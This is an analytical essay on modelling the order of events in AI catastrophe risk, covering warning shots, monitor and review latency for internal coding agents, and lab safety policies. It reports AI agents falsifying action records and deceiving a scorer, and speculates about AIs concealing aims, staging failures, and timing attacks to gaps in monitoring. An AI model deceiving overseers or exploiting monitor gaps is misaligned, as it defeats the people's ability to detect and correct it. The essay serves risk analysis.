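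Sceptics reply that nobody can observe a warning shot directly, because calling an incident a warning is an interpretation. The incident has to be mild enough for people to survive, so others can dismiss it as a minor bug, since fixed. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics of AI risk expected that a series of incidents killing 100,000 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. People are often poor at predicting their own reactions, and a real disaster might change their estimate more. But an incident large enough to convince everyone might come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

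The same page suggests agreeing in advance that a particular event would be a reason to act, ideally with concrete commitments. This would shorten the third and fourth steps, because people would not have to argue afterwards about what the incident meant. In the worked example, an agreement that cut the average response time from four years to one would lower the chance that deployment comes first from 0.67 to 0.47.

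A response can also create false confidence. Suppose developers train each new model against every kind of misbehaviour they have caught. Recorded incidents will become rarer whether the training makes models safer or better at avoiding detection, so developers can't tell which has happened from the count alone. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions, after problems with both in July. It accepts that future incidents may not look like this one and says it is also working on more general methods.

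We can add false confidence to the race. Suppose only half of all warnings lead to an effective response. If people treat each incident afresh, a later warning can still succeed after a failed response. The rate of useful warnings falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per year, and deployment comes first with probability 0.60. If a narrow fix instead convinces everyone that the problem is solved, they ignore later warnings and the probability rises to 0.73.

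Habituation could have a similar effect. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI was right to tell them, and each notice gives someone a chance to respond. But if such notices become routine, readers may stop distinguishing the serious ones from the rest.

Companies also have some control over whether outsiders notice an incident. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew while drafting and editing their report that it might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their conclusions, but when companies decide whom to invite, there will probably be fewer warnings from the companies that most need them.

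### Systems that hide the warning

The most serious doubt about warning shots is that an AI system might conceal its aims. If a system planned to seize control and understood that people would restrict it after a failed attempt, it would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed. People might then see no incident before the catastrophe. The system could even stage a minor failure to lead developers to trust the wrong safeguard.

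Others expect at least some systems to act too early. Intelligent people often attempt foolish things, and current AI models do impressive work but also make strange mistakes. If many different systems have harmful aims, one of the less capable or less patient ones is likely to expose the others. This argument is weaker if most systems are copies of a few models, because the copies may have the same aims and be equally patient.

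The evidence from July is mixed. The agents made little effort to hide from people and left tens of thousands of messages discussing their plans. Some refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop it. But the agents also investigated ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had in places run a different command from the one it appeared to run. All the cases they found were small in scale.

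In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gives her personal view of what she and her fellow investigators saw. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, but the same techniques would alter records that people read. She thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on deceiving human investigators. She expects that within about six months of August 2026, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company. She is therefore not sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

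The timing is uncertain because her forecast rests largely on one incident and how much further it went than those of six months earlier. The concern about order holds whatever the date, because a warning may never come if systems become able to conceal their misbehaviour first.

An analyst can represent this by adding a state to the chain. Suppose effective concealment arrives at a rate of 0.5 per year and prevents all later warnings. The first warning must now come before both deployment and concealment, and the chance that deployment comes before a completed response is

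1 − [0.5/(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5)] × (1/1.25) = 0.68

The figure was 0.47 without concealment. With concealment, it would still be 0.60 even if the response were instant, because most of the risk then comes from histories without a warning. Better detection would help more, as would safeguards that developers put in place before any incident.

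## Order among the safeguards around a deployed AI system

The races so far have been between events that affect the whole world and have taken years, but order can also matter over minutes or weeks inside a single company. A monitor may raise an alarm before or after an AI agent finishes a harmful action, and a reviewer may check a change to the company's software before or after it goes live.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied such cases for an AI agent that writes code inside the company that built it. Under their definition, people have lost control when they can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

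### A hazard analysis of an internal coding agent

They applied three methods from other safety-critical industries, which they preferred to fault trees because they expected many hazards to come from interactions between working parts:

- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written plan for missing responsibilities and missing feedback.
- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) takes each command that a person or system can give and asks how it could lead to harm. One of its standard questions is whether the command could come too early, too late or out of order.
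- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for harm that arises when ordinary variations in people's and machines' work combine, even though nothing has broken.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic company, which they reconstructed from AI developers' published safety frameworks and risk reports, legislation, and research on controlling AI agents. They assumed it already had monitoring, human code review, restricted environments for some agents, and a process for handling incidents.

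The result is a list of hazards without probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards because only the developers have data on how often each occurs. They acknowledge that other analysts could draw up a different list from the same documents. For STPA, a language model generated about 250 ways commands could go wrong, and a second instance grouped them into about 30 types. The findings are therefore best read as hypotheses about how such a company could fail.

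### A stop command that comes too late

In one of these hazards, the safety team orders an agent to shut down after the agent has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger but had to wait for approval, or the alert may have sat in a queue. Automated systems may also have picked up the output before the command arrived.

This is a priority-OR gate, "harmful action finishes POR agent halted", because the harm is no smaller if the halt never comes. Suppose a harmful action takes 20 minutes on average, and detecting it and halting the agent takes 30. Both times are exponential, both clocks start together, and the figures are invented. The rates are 3 and 2 per hour, so the action finishes first with probability

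3/(3 + 2) = 0.6

Halving the average detection time to 15 minutes doubles the detection rate to 4 per hour and lowers the probability to 3/7, or about 0.43. Making the action take twice as long would lower the probability to the same value. To bring it down to 0.1, the company would need an average detection time of about 2.2 minutes.

Carlucci and colleagues propose requiring detection and intervention to be faster than any safety-relevant action. Being faster on average is not enough. In this model, a company that detects and halts actions in half the time they take, on average, would still be too late to stop one in three.

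The benefit of halving the detection time also depends on how much the times vary.

| How the times vary | Action finishes first, 30-minute detection | Action finishes first, 15-minute detection |
|---|---|---|
| Both exponential | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Action exponential, detection always takes the same time | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Both always take the same time | 1 | 0 |

If detection times are exponential with an average of 30 minutes, 28 per cent of detections take less than 10 minutes. A company whose staff check alerts every half hour would have few detections that quick, so the first row would be too optimistic for it.

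Real procedures also have several steps. Under rules it announced in August 2026, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to respond to the most serious alerts. If each step took 30 minutes on average, a 20-minute action would finish first with probability 0.84. The 30-minute figures are limits rather than averages, so the actual probability should be lower, but the calculation shows how a second step adds to the risk.

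日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a secondary report on OpenAI's November rules, states that the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the command. This matters little if people take half an hour to decide to give the command. If the average time from the start of the action to the halt were 35 seconds, the action would finish first only 3 per cent of the time. Halting an action that quickly requires automatic stops, which OpenAI uses for some activity.

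The priority-OR gate is less suitable for modeling false alarms, because it always counts an earlier stop as better. Carlucci and colleagues point out that halting an agent halfway through a task can leave a system corrupted. A false alarm may also make staff slower to obey the next alarm. A priority-OR gate with constant rates cannot represent this effect, because the halt rate would have to fall after each false alarm.

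### Review that finishes after the merge

Programmers propose changes to shared code, and the company merges each change once it has passed review. In the study's model, a separate monitor examines the agent's working session and gives it a risk score. Carlucci and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI both described this monitoring as happening after the session ends, so the score may arrive after the company has merged the change. In that case, the reviewer has to decide without the score, relying on the code, the agent's explanation and the developer's endorsement.

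With this kind of monitoring, the monitor starts later than the agent. If it starts only when the session ends, halving its processing time does not prevent harm the agent does during the session. OpenAI has since moved part of its monitoring earlier, using detectors that run continuously as the model generates text.

For a harmful change, the gate is "change merged POR warning arrives". This gate treats the merge as final, but the company can still undo it. When the warning is late, there is a second race between reversing the change and the harm it would do. If the harm takes two days on average and the warning and reversal together take half a day on average, the harm comes first with probability 0.2, assuming constant rates. That assumption is doubtful here, since a change gets harder to remove as other code comes to depend on it.

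Another remedy is to hold each change until the monitor has finished. Carlucci and colleagues suggest slowing the agent or holding back its output whenever oversight falls behind. A sequence-enforcing gate is a fair model of software that blocks the merge until a score arrives, as long as the block works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly lists code review among "blocking interventions" and treats asynchronous monitoring separately.

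Blocking flagged changes until they are reviewed delays the work instead of the safeguard, and the delay can grow quickly as arrivals approach the reviewers' capacity. Suppose reviewers can clear 50 flagged changes in a 40-hour week, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed handling times. The average time from flag to verdict, in weeks, is 1/(50 − λ), where λ is the number of changes flagged per week.

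| Flagged changes per week | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 working hours |
| 45 | 8 working hours |
| 49 | 40 working hours |

Going from 45 to 49 changes a week makes the wait five times as long. Carlucci and colleagues expect agents to produce more changes while the number of reviewers stays fixed, which would move a company towards the bottom of this table. Managers would then have a strong reason to relax the block.

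### A new model under old monitors

The order of an upgrade and its safeguards also matters. When a company replaces its coding agent's model with a newer one, the agent's behaviour can change suddenly while the monitors are still tuned to the old model. Carlucci and colleagues call this a "model swap discontinuity". For example, staff might start using a new model before its testing is complete.

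The obvious gate is "new model in use POR monitors recalibrated", with "in use" defined as general use so that engineers can recalibrate during a restricted trial. If "in use" included the trial, the gate could fail at every upgrade, since engineers may need to observe the new model before they can tune the monitors to it.

Upgrades also recur, so the monitors do not stay recalibrated. A two-state Markov chain handles this better than a gate that fails once. If upgrades come every ten weeks on average and recalibration takes two, the rates are 0.1 and 0.5 per week, and in the long run the monitors are out of date for

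0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 17 per cent

of the time. Recalibrating in one week reduces this to 9 per cent. An outdated monitor may still catch much of what it used to, so these figures measure exposure to a weaker safeguard, and harm needs a further event during that time.

### A backup reviewer as a spare

Some safeguards stand idle until another fails. If the company in the study loses confidence in its main system, it can fall back on a weaker but more trusted model or on a human-led process. In a fault tree, the fallback would be the standby input of a spare gate.

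Like the diesel generator, a standby reviewer can fail while idle. The people who knew the procedure may have left, or their access to the code may have lapsed, and nobody finds out until the reviewer is needed. Suppose such failures occur at a rate of 0.5 per year. After a year without a test, the chance that the reviewer has failed is 39 per cent. If the company tests the reviewer every three months and repairs any failure it finds, the chance never exceeds 12 per cent.

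A warm spare normally fails more slowly on standby than in service, but human reviewers may fail faster on standby, losing skill and attention because they have little to do. Carlucci and colleagues include two related hazards, in which staff trust a system too much after a long run of good results, or stop responding to alerts that usually prove harmless. A reviewer who fails faster on standby would have a dormancy factor above 1. With a factor of 2, the warm-spare formula gives a 1.3 per cent chance that both parts fail within a year at the rate used for the pumps. The plain AND gate gave 0.9 per cent, so its result would no longer be a safe upper limit.

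A spare gate also assumes that something detects the main part's failure and switches to the spare. A power cut is obvious, but a monitor that misses a harmful change looks the same as one that had nothing to find. The public documents also do not identify who has the authority to pause or reroute the use of a model, though Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned this authority privately. If nobody has it, a working backup may never be used.

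The backup should also differ from the main safeguard. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a language model checking another model's code may have the same blind spots, so one weakness could defeat both.

### One policy behind several safeguards

A company's safety and security teams set the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the alert thresholds. In the FRAM model, these policies affect all four main activities at once: the developer's work, the agent's work, the review and the monitoring. A bad policy therefore resembles the trigger of a functional-dependency gate, with the safeguards' failures as its dependent events.

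The resemblance is only partial, because a flood ruins both pumps completely and at once. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slow drift over weeks or months, in which staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and leave review rules unchanged while the workload grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but each reduces the margin of safety, so the safeguards weaken together without any of them failing outright.

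In an invented example, three safeguards each miss a harmful change with probability 0.1 when the policy is sound and 0.5 when it is outdated. The policy is outdated 10% of the time.

| Model | Chance that all three miss a harmful change |
|---|---|
| Independent safeguards with the same average miss rate | 0.3% |
| Outdated policy weakens all three | 1.3% |
| Functional-dependency gate: outdated policy disables all three | 10.1% |

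Treating the safeguards as independent understates the risk by a factor of about five, and using the functional-dependency gate overstates it by a factor of more than seven. Modeling the middle row requires tracking the state of the policy, with different miss probabilities in each state. This kind of model can also represent order, since a harmful change is more likely to get through if it arrives after the policy has drifted and before anyone corrects the drift.

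### Company rules that put safeguards first

AI developers have adopted rules that require safeguards to come before deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company deploys a model with a High level of dangerous capability. For a model with a Critical level, safeguards must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

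GPT-6 Astra was a test of both parts of the rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra tasks still had to be moved to more secure systems.

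OpenAI acted quickly once it had the result, but the model had acquired its capability before all the stricter controls were in place. A rule triggered by a measurement can't prevent this, because the company has to build the model before measuring it. To be sure the safeguards come first, a developer would have to train each model under the safeguards for the highest capability level it might reach.

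The order at release was better. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient, and the release began two days later. As evidence, OpenAI described simulated tests in which its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. It also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. These are reasons to think that the safeguards had improved, but OpenAI wanted to release the model and also decided when the safeguards were good enough. A fault tree would record "safeguards complete" as a fact, although it was the company's own judgement.

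OpenAI is also changing the rule as part of a rewrite of its framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Still, OpenAI began the rewrite just as a model was approaching the framework's top threshold.

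According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment with company plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk themselves.

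Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. The argument is serious, but it means that whether safeguards come before capability now depends on what competitors do. The policy's new safety roadmap doesn't restore the order, because Anthropic can revise the roadmap's public goals. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on testing its own safeguards, was due by 1 January 2027. Anthropic met it almost three months early, but a calendar deadline can't ensure that a safeguard is ready before the capability it is meant to control.

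The rules can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Most of the revisions that Anthropic (2026) describes were clarifications or additions to oversight. Earlier, Anthropic had completed one set of safety evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then loosened the rule by extending the interval to six months. It said that the extra days had improved the tests and that the risk was minimal, which is plausible for so short a delay.

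An analyst who represented either company's rule with a sequence-enforcing gate would leave out the very failure that the rule exists to prevent. A promise needs a basic event of its own, "company waives or weakens the rule", which can occur while a finished model is waiting for its safeguards:

release without safeguards = rule waived POR safeguards complete

Suppose safeguards take six months on average after the model is ready, a rate of 2 per year, and the company waives the rule at a rate of 0.5 per year, releasing the model at once if it does. The probability that the company releases the model before the safeguards are ready is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. It would be 0 with a sequence-enforcing gate and 1 with no rule and an immediate release. The rule therefore helps a great deal in this example, but it helps less when safeguards are hard to build. The probability rises to 0.5 if they take two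 years on average, or if they take six months but a competitor's release raises the waiver rate to 2 per year.

A developer can also keep the order without a binding promise. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards first. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in general release. The difference matters for a fault tree because delaying training postpones the capability itself, while delaying release still lets the company build the model and use it internally.

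*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin that includes the loss of Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including the delay of an earlier model. Past restraint is evidence for a low waiver rate, but it does not show how the company would act under greater pressure.

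Mathur describes legal requirements that Amodei has also proposed. Developers would have to assess the risks before training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and regulators could block work they considered too dangerous. Under such a law, a company could no longer waive the rule by itself. The company could still break the law, and a government could weaken it, so the tree would need events for both.

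## Whether a static tree can represent order well enough

Most current models of AI risk are static. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes them as snapshots that each show one likely path to harm and assume that the defences don't change. An analyst can still account for order to some extent in a static model by how they word its events. Dynamic gates are worth the extra work only if careful wording is not enough.

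### How published AI risk models treat order

Barrett and Baum's fault tree for a seed AI represents some of the order of events. Under the condition that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe, they list three approaches to safety and five ways each can fail, such as a flawed theory or a coding error. They split each of these 15 failures into two events, one before takeoff and one during it, where takeoff is the period when the AI improves itself. An OR gate joins each pair, so a failure in either phase is enough.

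In another version of this branch, Barrett and Baum label two gates "AND/OR?" because they do not know which is right. If the top one is an AND gate, measures taken during takeoff can make up for a failure of those built in before it, but if it is an OR gate, both sets of measures must work. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four measures built in before takeoff has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and that the measures taken during it have a combined 50 per cent chance of failing. The attempt to make the goals safe then fails 3 per cent of the time if both uncertain gates are AND gates, and 97 per cent of the time if both are OR gates. Replacing an AND gate with a PAND gate rarely makes so much difference, so an analyst with limited time should first settle which gates are AND and which are OR.

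Barrett and Baum also make several claims about order that appear only in their text. If someone builds the seed AI early, takeoff may be slower and easier to contain, but people will have had less time to design safe goals. Technology that enhances human abilities could help people keep up with AI, but not if it arrives after the seed AI. The first AI to gain a decisive advantage may keep it, so an AI designed to restrain others would have to gain that advantage first. The claim about an early seed AI is especially hard to add to a static tree, because an earlier date could lower the probability of failure in one branch and raise it in another.

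Other researchers have drawn a larger map of the hypotheses behind AI risk. It distinguishes aligning an advanced AI ahead of time from correcting it along the way, which is a difference in order. But its arrows show which beliefs bear on which others, not the order in which events happen.

A preprint from June 2026 estimates a 12.8 per cent chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which joins a fault tree for the causes of an event to an event tree for its consequences. The calculation multiplies the probability of each of six threats by the chance that all the barriers against it fail, and adds the results. It doesn't include timing, so a kill switch lowers the estimated risk by the same amount whether developers install it before or after they need it.

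*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, developed mainly on cyberattacks that use AI. The method estimates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. To find the chance of success, the researchers divide the attack into steps, and experts estimate the chance of completing each step, assuming that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

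A fixed order suits this case, because an attacker has to get into a system before running malicious code on it. The method can also represent a race between attacker and defender. Suppose an attack has five steps that take an average of one day each, and defenders detect it at a rate of 0.1 per day (invented figures). The attacker finishes each step before detection with probability 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and all five with probability 0.62. If AI halves the time per step, the probability of finishing all five rises to 0.78. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the exact answer, provided that the experts consider speed as well as skill when they estimate each one.

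Murray and colleagues considered Markov models, which make timing explicit, but rejected them because they have many states and analysts can rarely observe their parameters. They chose a static model because it was practical given scarce data and a forecast of only one year.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares fault trees with other methods and gives an AI example of each. In its fault tree, the top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign destabilising an election, and one condition is that human overseers fail to detect the fakes. Overseers might detect the fakes only after the vote, so this condition has to mean "fail to detect the fakes in time".

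A limited search found no published model of AI catastrophe with dynamic gates, though one may exist.

### Writing the order into an event

The words "in time" are the basis of the strongest objection to dynamic gates. If an analyst can put the order into the definition of an event, an ordinary AND gate will do. For the race between capability and alignment, the tree becomes

bad outcome = dangerous capability arrives AND alignment is inadequate when it arrives

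At the rates used earlier, 0.3 per year for capability and 0.1 for alignment, capability has a 77.7 per cent chance of arriving within five years. If it does, there is an 83.5 per cent chance that alignment is still inadequate when it arrives. Multiplying the two gives 64.8 per cent, exactly the result of the priority-OR gate.

As the objection says, a static tree can give the right total for any order-dependent outcome if someone supplies the right probability for the redefined event. But that probability is hard to find. The analyst got the 83.5 per cent by dividing the priority-OR result by the chance that capability arrives, and so had to solve the dynamic problem before drawing the static tree.

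The alternative is to ask an expert for the number, but the right answer depends on the period.

| Period | Capability arrives | Alignment is inadequate when it arrives | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25.9% | 95.4% | 24.7% |
| 5 years | 77.7% | 83.5% | 64.8% |
| 10 years | 95.0% | 77.5% | 73.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

If capability arrives within a year, alignment has had less than a year to arrive first. An expert with no deadline in mind would put the chance that capability arrives before alignment at 75 per cent. Using that answer in a one-year tree would give a risk of 19 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

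The redefined event also makes it easy to misjudge the effect of a delay. Suppose capability cannot arrive for another two years. Its chance of arriving within five years then drops from 77.7 to 59.3 per cent. The delay also gives alignment two more years, which lowers the probability of the redefined event, so the correct risk is 42.9 per cent. An analyst who changes only the chance of capability arriving would get 49.5 per cent. The mistake is worse with no deadline. The delay then lowers the risk from 75 to 61 per cent, but the same analyst would find no reduction, because capability is still certain to arrive eventually.

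Three experts could also agree on the 75 per cent for different reasons and disagree about what to do.

| Expert's view | Risk after a two-year delay |
|---|---|
| Capability arrives at 0.3 per year, alignment at 0.1 | 61% |
| Capability arrives at 0.03 per year, alignment at 0.01 | 74% |
| Adequate alignment is either impossible (75%) or already here (25%) | 75% |

All three experts would put the same number in the static tree, but only the one in the first row has much reason to support the delay. The tree does not contain the information needed to explain why.

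Redefined events can also depend on one another in ways their names don't show. Suppose two developers each reach dangerous capability at a rate of 0.15 per year, while adequate alignment arrives at a rate of 0.1 per year. With no deadline, each developer has a 60 per cent chance of reaching dangerous capability before alignment arrives. A tree that treats these as independent events gives an 84 per cent chance that at least one developer does so. The correct figure is 75 per cent, because both events depend on the same alignment date, and a later date makes both more likely.

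An analyst can avoid all these mistakes by keeping the timing calculation with the tree and repeating it after every change. The calculation would be dynamic, even though the diagram would contain only static gates.

### Which way a static tree errs

Even without redefining any events, an analyst can often tell whether a static tree's result is too high or too low. A plain AND gate overstates the risk when only one order of failures is harmful, or when a spare cannot fail while idle. The building's static tree had both errors, and it gave a 10.2 per cent chance of a blackout when the correct figure was 5.6 per cent.

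The error goes the other way when one failure makes the next more likely. Suppose an AI company has two review teams, each of which breaks down at a rate of 0.1 per year. If one breaks down, the other takes on its work, and the remaining team's rate triples to 0.3. The chance of losing both within a year is 2.5 per cent, while a plain AND gate with the original rates gives 0.9 per cent. When failures are rare, the AND gate underestimates the chance of losing both by roughly the factor by which the second rate rises, here about three.

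The two kinds of error can cancel. If only one order is harmful, but the earlier failure doubles the rate of the later one, a plain AND gate for two rare failures gives about the right probability. If the earlier failure instead multiplies the later rate by six, the gate understates the risk by a factor of about three. An analyst therefore can't call a static result cautious without checking whether some failures speed up others.

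Protective events cause the largest errors. A static tree can ignore the protective event, which overstates the risk, or count it whenever it occurs within the period, even if it comes too late to help, which understates the risk. The correct figure always lies between these two estimates, and for the race they can be far apart.

| Period | Alignment counts whenever it arrives | Correct risk | Tree ignores alignment |
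|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23.5% | 24.7% | 25.9% |
| 5 years | 47.1% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| 20 years | 13.5% | 75.0% | 99.8% |

The risk in the left-hand column falls after five years because alignment becomes more likely to arrive by the end of the period.

The gap between the two static results is the chance that both events occur within the period, because order can matter only if both do. The gap is 2.5 percentage points over one year, 31 over five and 86 over twenty. Order hardly matters when the chance of both events occurring is small, but the tree needs a timing calculation when it is large.

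The test supports Murray and colleagues' choice, as long as the defences they model are unlikely to change much within a year. A forecast to 2070 is different because most of the threats and most of the barriers have time to arrive. The preprint's 90 per cent range of 11.3 to 14.4 per cent reflects uncertainty about its input probabilities, but not about whether the threats or the barriers arrive first.

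### Event trees and time-indexed networks

Event trees, like dynamic fault trees, can include order. An event tree works forward from an initiating event through yes-or-no questions. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the initiating event is a company releasing a model that can create very convincing phishing schemes, without sufficient safeguards. The questions that follow are whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, if so, whether existing defences detect the new method, and if not, whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure.

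An event tree suits the building well. The initiating event is that the grid fails, which has a 39.3 per cent chance of happening within the year. The next question is whether the switch has already failed, and if it still works, the last is whether the diesel breaks down before the end of the year. The probabilities for those two branches are 4.4 and 10.3 per cent, so the chance of a blackout is

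0.393 × [0.044 + (0.956 × 0.103)] = 0.056

This matches the Markov chain, but as with the redefined event, the branch probabilities have to come from a separate timing calculation. The 4.4 per cent is the chance that the switch failed first, given that the grid fails within the year.

An event tree's fixed order of questions becomes a problem when events can happen in any order. A warning shot, a dangerous deployment and effective concealment can occur in six orders. An analyst could draw six branches, but ten such events would need more than 3.6 million. An event tree is therefore most useful after an accident has begun, when safeguards respond in a known sequence, and less useful for the years beforehand, when the main question is which event will come first.

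A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect events or conditions that affect one another's probabilities. Each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the items that point to it. This makes it easy to include a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, that affects several steps. Murray and colleagues embed small fault and event trees in such a network for this reason. But a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

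A time-indexed network avoids this by including a separate copy of each item for every month or year. Attacks in March can then affect defences in April, which affect attacks in May, without creating a loop. The copies also record order. For the race, each month's copies show whether capability and alignment have arrived, and the bad outcome occurs if, in any month, capability has arrived and alignment has not.

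The length of the time step affects the result because the network cannot represent the order of two events that occur in the same step. With yearly steps, the five-year risk is 61.5 per cent if such ties count as safe and 68.0 per cent if they count as dangerous. With monthly steps, the range narrows to between 64.6 and 65.1 per cent, and the correct value is 64.8 per cent.

Jackson and colleagues consider time-indexed models technically feasible, but warn that they need many more parameters and add a lot of uncertainty. The number of extra parameters depends on the model. The monthly network for the race contains 60 copies of each item but needs only two parameters, because the same two monthly probabilities apply throughout. More are needed when the probabilities change over time or when many items affect each other. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs a table of 1,024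 probabilities, one for each combination, unless the analyst simplifies it.

For a problem as small as the race, choosing between a monthly network and a dynamic fault tree is mostly a matter of convenience, because both model changes of state over time using the same two rates. The network is easier to extend to feedback and new evidence, while the fault tree shows more directly which sequences cause the top event.

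### Missing data

The most practical objection to these dynamic models is that nobody has the data for them. Workshop participants doubted that more complicated models were justified when the evidence was sparse, noisy or biased. They worried that extra detail would give a false sense of accuracy and make results depend heavily on weak assumptions.

Collecting expert estimates also takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Adding parameters makes this worse because there are more possible correlations between them. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs, while ten form 45. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system good at one step of an attack is probably good at others.

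The order of two ordinary failures often matters less than the uncertainty in their rates, which is a good reason to keep a plain AND gate for them.

This reason is weaker when one of the events is protective. Suppose the alignment rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3 per year. The five-year risk in the race then lies between 48 and 73 per cent. The static version that counts alignment whenever it arrives gives 47 per cent at a rate of 0.1, so choosing the wrong gate moves the result below the whole range produced by uncertainty about the rate.

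A dynamic model can also support some conclusions without reliable numbers. For example, it can show that a general slowdown leaves the eventual risk in the simple race unchanged. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that two models can give different estimates of a risk but the same answer about which intervention would reduce it most. That shared answer may be more useful for a decision than an accurate estimate of the total risk.

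Analysts cannot yet check either kind of model against past AI catastrophes, because none have happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing how much a model's results change with its assumptions, and comparing several models with different structures. Comparing static and dynamic versions of the same tree would be useful. If they give similar results, the analyst can keep the simpler static version. If not, the difference shows how much the results depend on order.

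### Gradual change

Another objection is that a fault tree needs events that happen at definite times, and some failures may not have any. Carlucci and colleagues gave this as one reason for not using fault trees, event trees or bow-tie diagrams in their study of coding agents. All three methods assume that an accident has a clear trigger, but there may be none if people lose control through many small changes in policy and habit.

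They also explain why they did not quantify the risk. Analysts of cyberattacks can use an established list of attack steps and decades of records, but no comparable list exists for loss of control. No past catastrophes are available to estimate a rate from, and tests of how likely models are to misbehave are still immature.

These criticisms apply to both static and dynamic trees, since both need events that either have or have not occurred. But gradual change is a bigger problem for dynamic gates. In a static tree, the analyst only has to decide whether an event has happened by the end of the period, while a PAND or priority-OR gate also requires the analyst to decide which event happened first.

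The analyst can sometimes measure how much this matters. Suppose nobody can date the arrival of capability or alignment closely enough to tell which came first when they fall within a year of each other. At the rates in the race, they fall that close together in 14 per cent of histories. Capability clearly comes first in 68 per cent, so the risk of 75 per cent becomes a range from 68 to 81. The range is wide enough to matter, but it still excludes the static results for twenty years. If the two changes took a decade each and overlapped for most of it, it would not be useful to ask which came first, and a model with several levels of capability and alignment would be better than a gate.

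Gradual change inside a company is harder to deal with. A Markov chain can include a state in which safeguards have weakened but not failed, as with the outdated policy that affected three safeguards at once. But someone has to notice the weakness first, and the methods Carlucci and colleagues used are better suited to finding it.

### Opponents who adapt

The most serious limitation concerns opponents who learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of attackers who use lessons from 100 failed phishing attempts to design the next one. A model that treats every attempt as independent and equally likely to succeed will understate the chance of an eventual breach.

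The size of the error depends on how quickly the attackers learn. Suppose their first attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. If that chance never changes, ten attempts have a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one breach. If each failure raises the next attempt's chance by a fifth, the figure is 23 per cent. A dynamic model can represent this by counting the failed attempts, just as it tracks a part's change from good to worn.

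An opponent who chooses when to act is much harder to represent. In the example of the company whose monitors were out of date 17 per cent of the time, an attack at a random moment would have a 17 per cent chance of meeting an outdated monitor. An attacker who could tell when the monitors were out of date, perhaps an AI agent working inside the company, could always wait for such a moment. A constant rate describes events that happen by chance, so it does not fit an attacker who waits for an opportunity.

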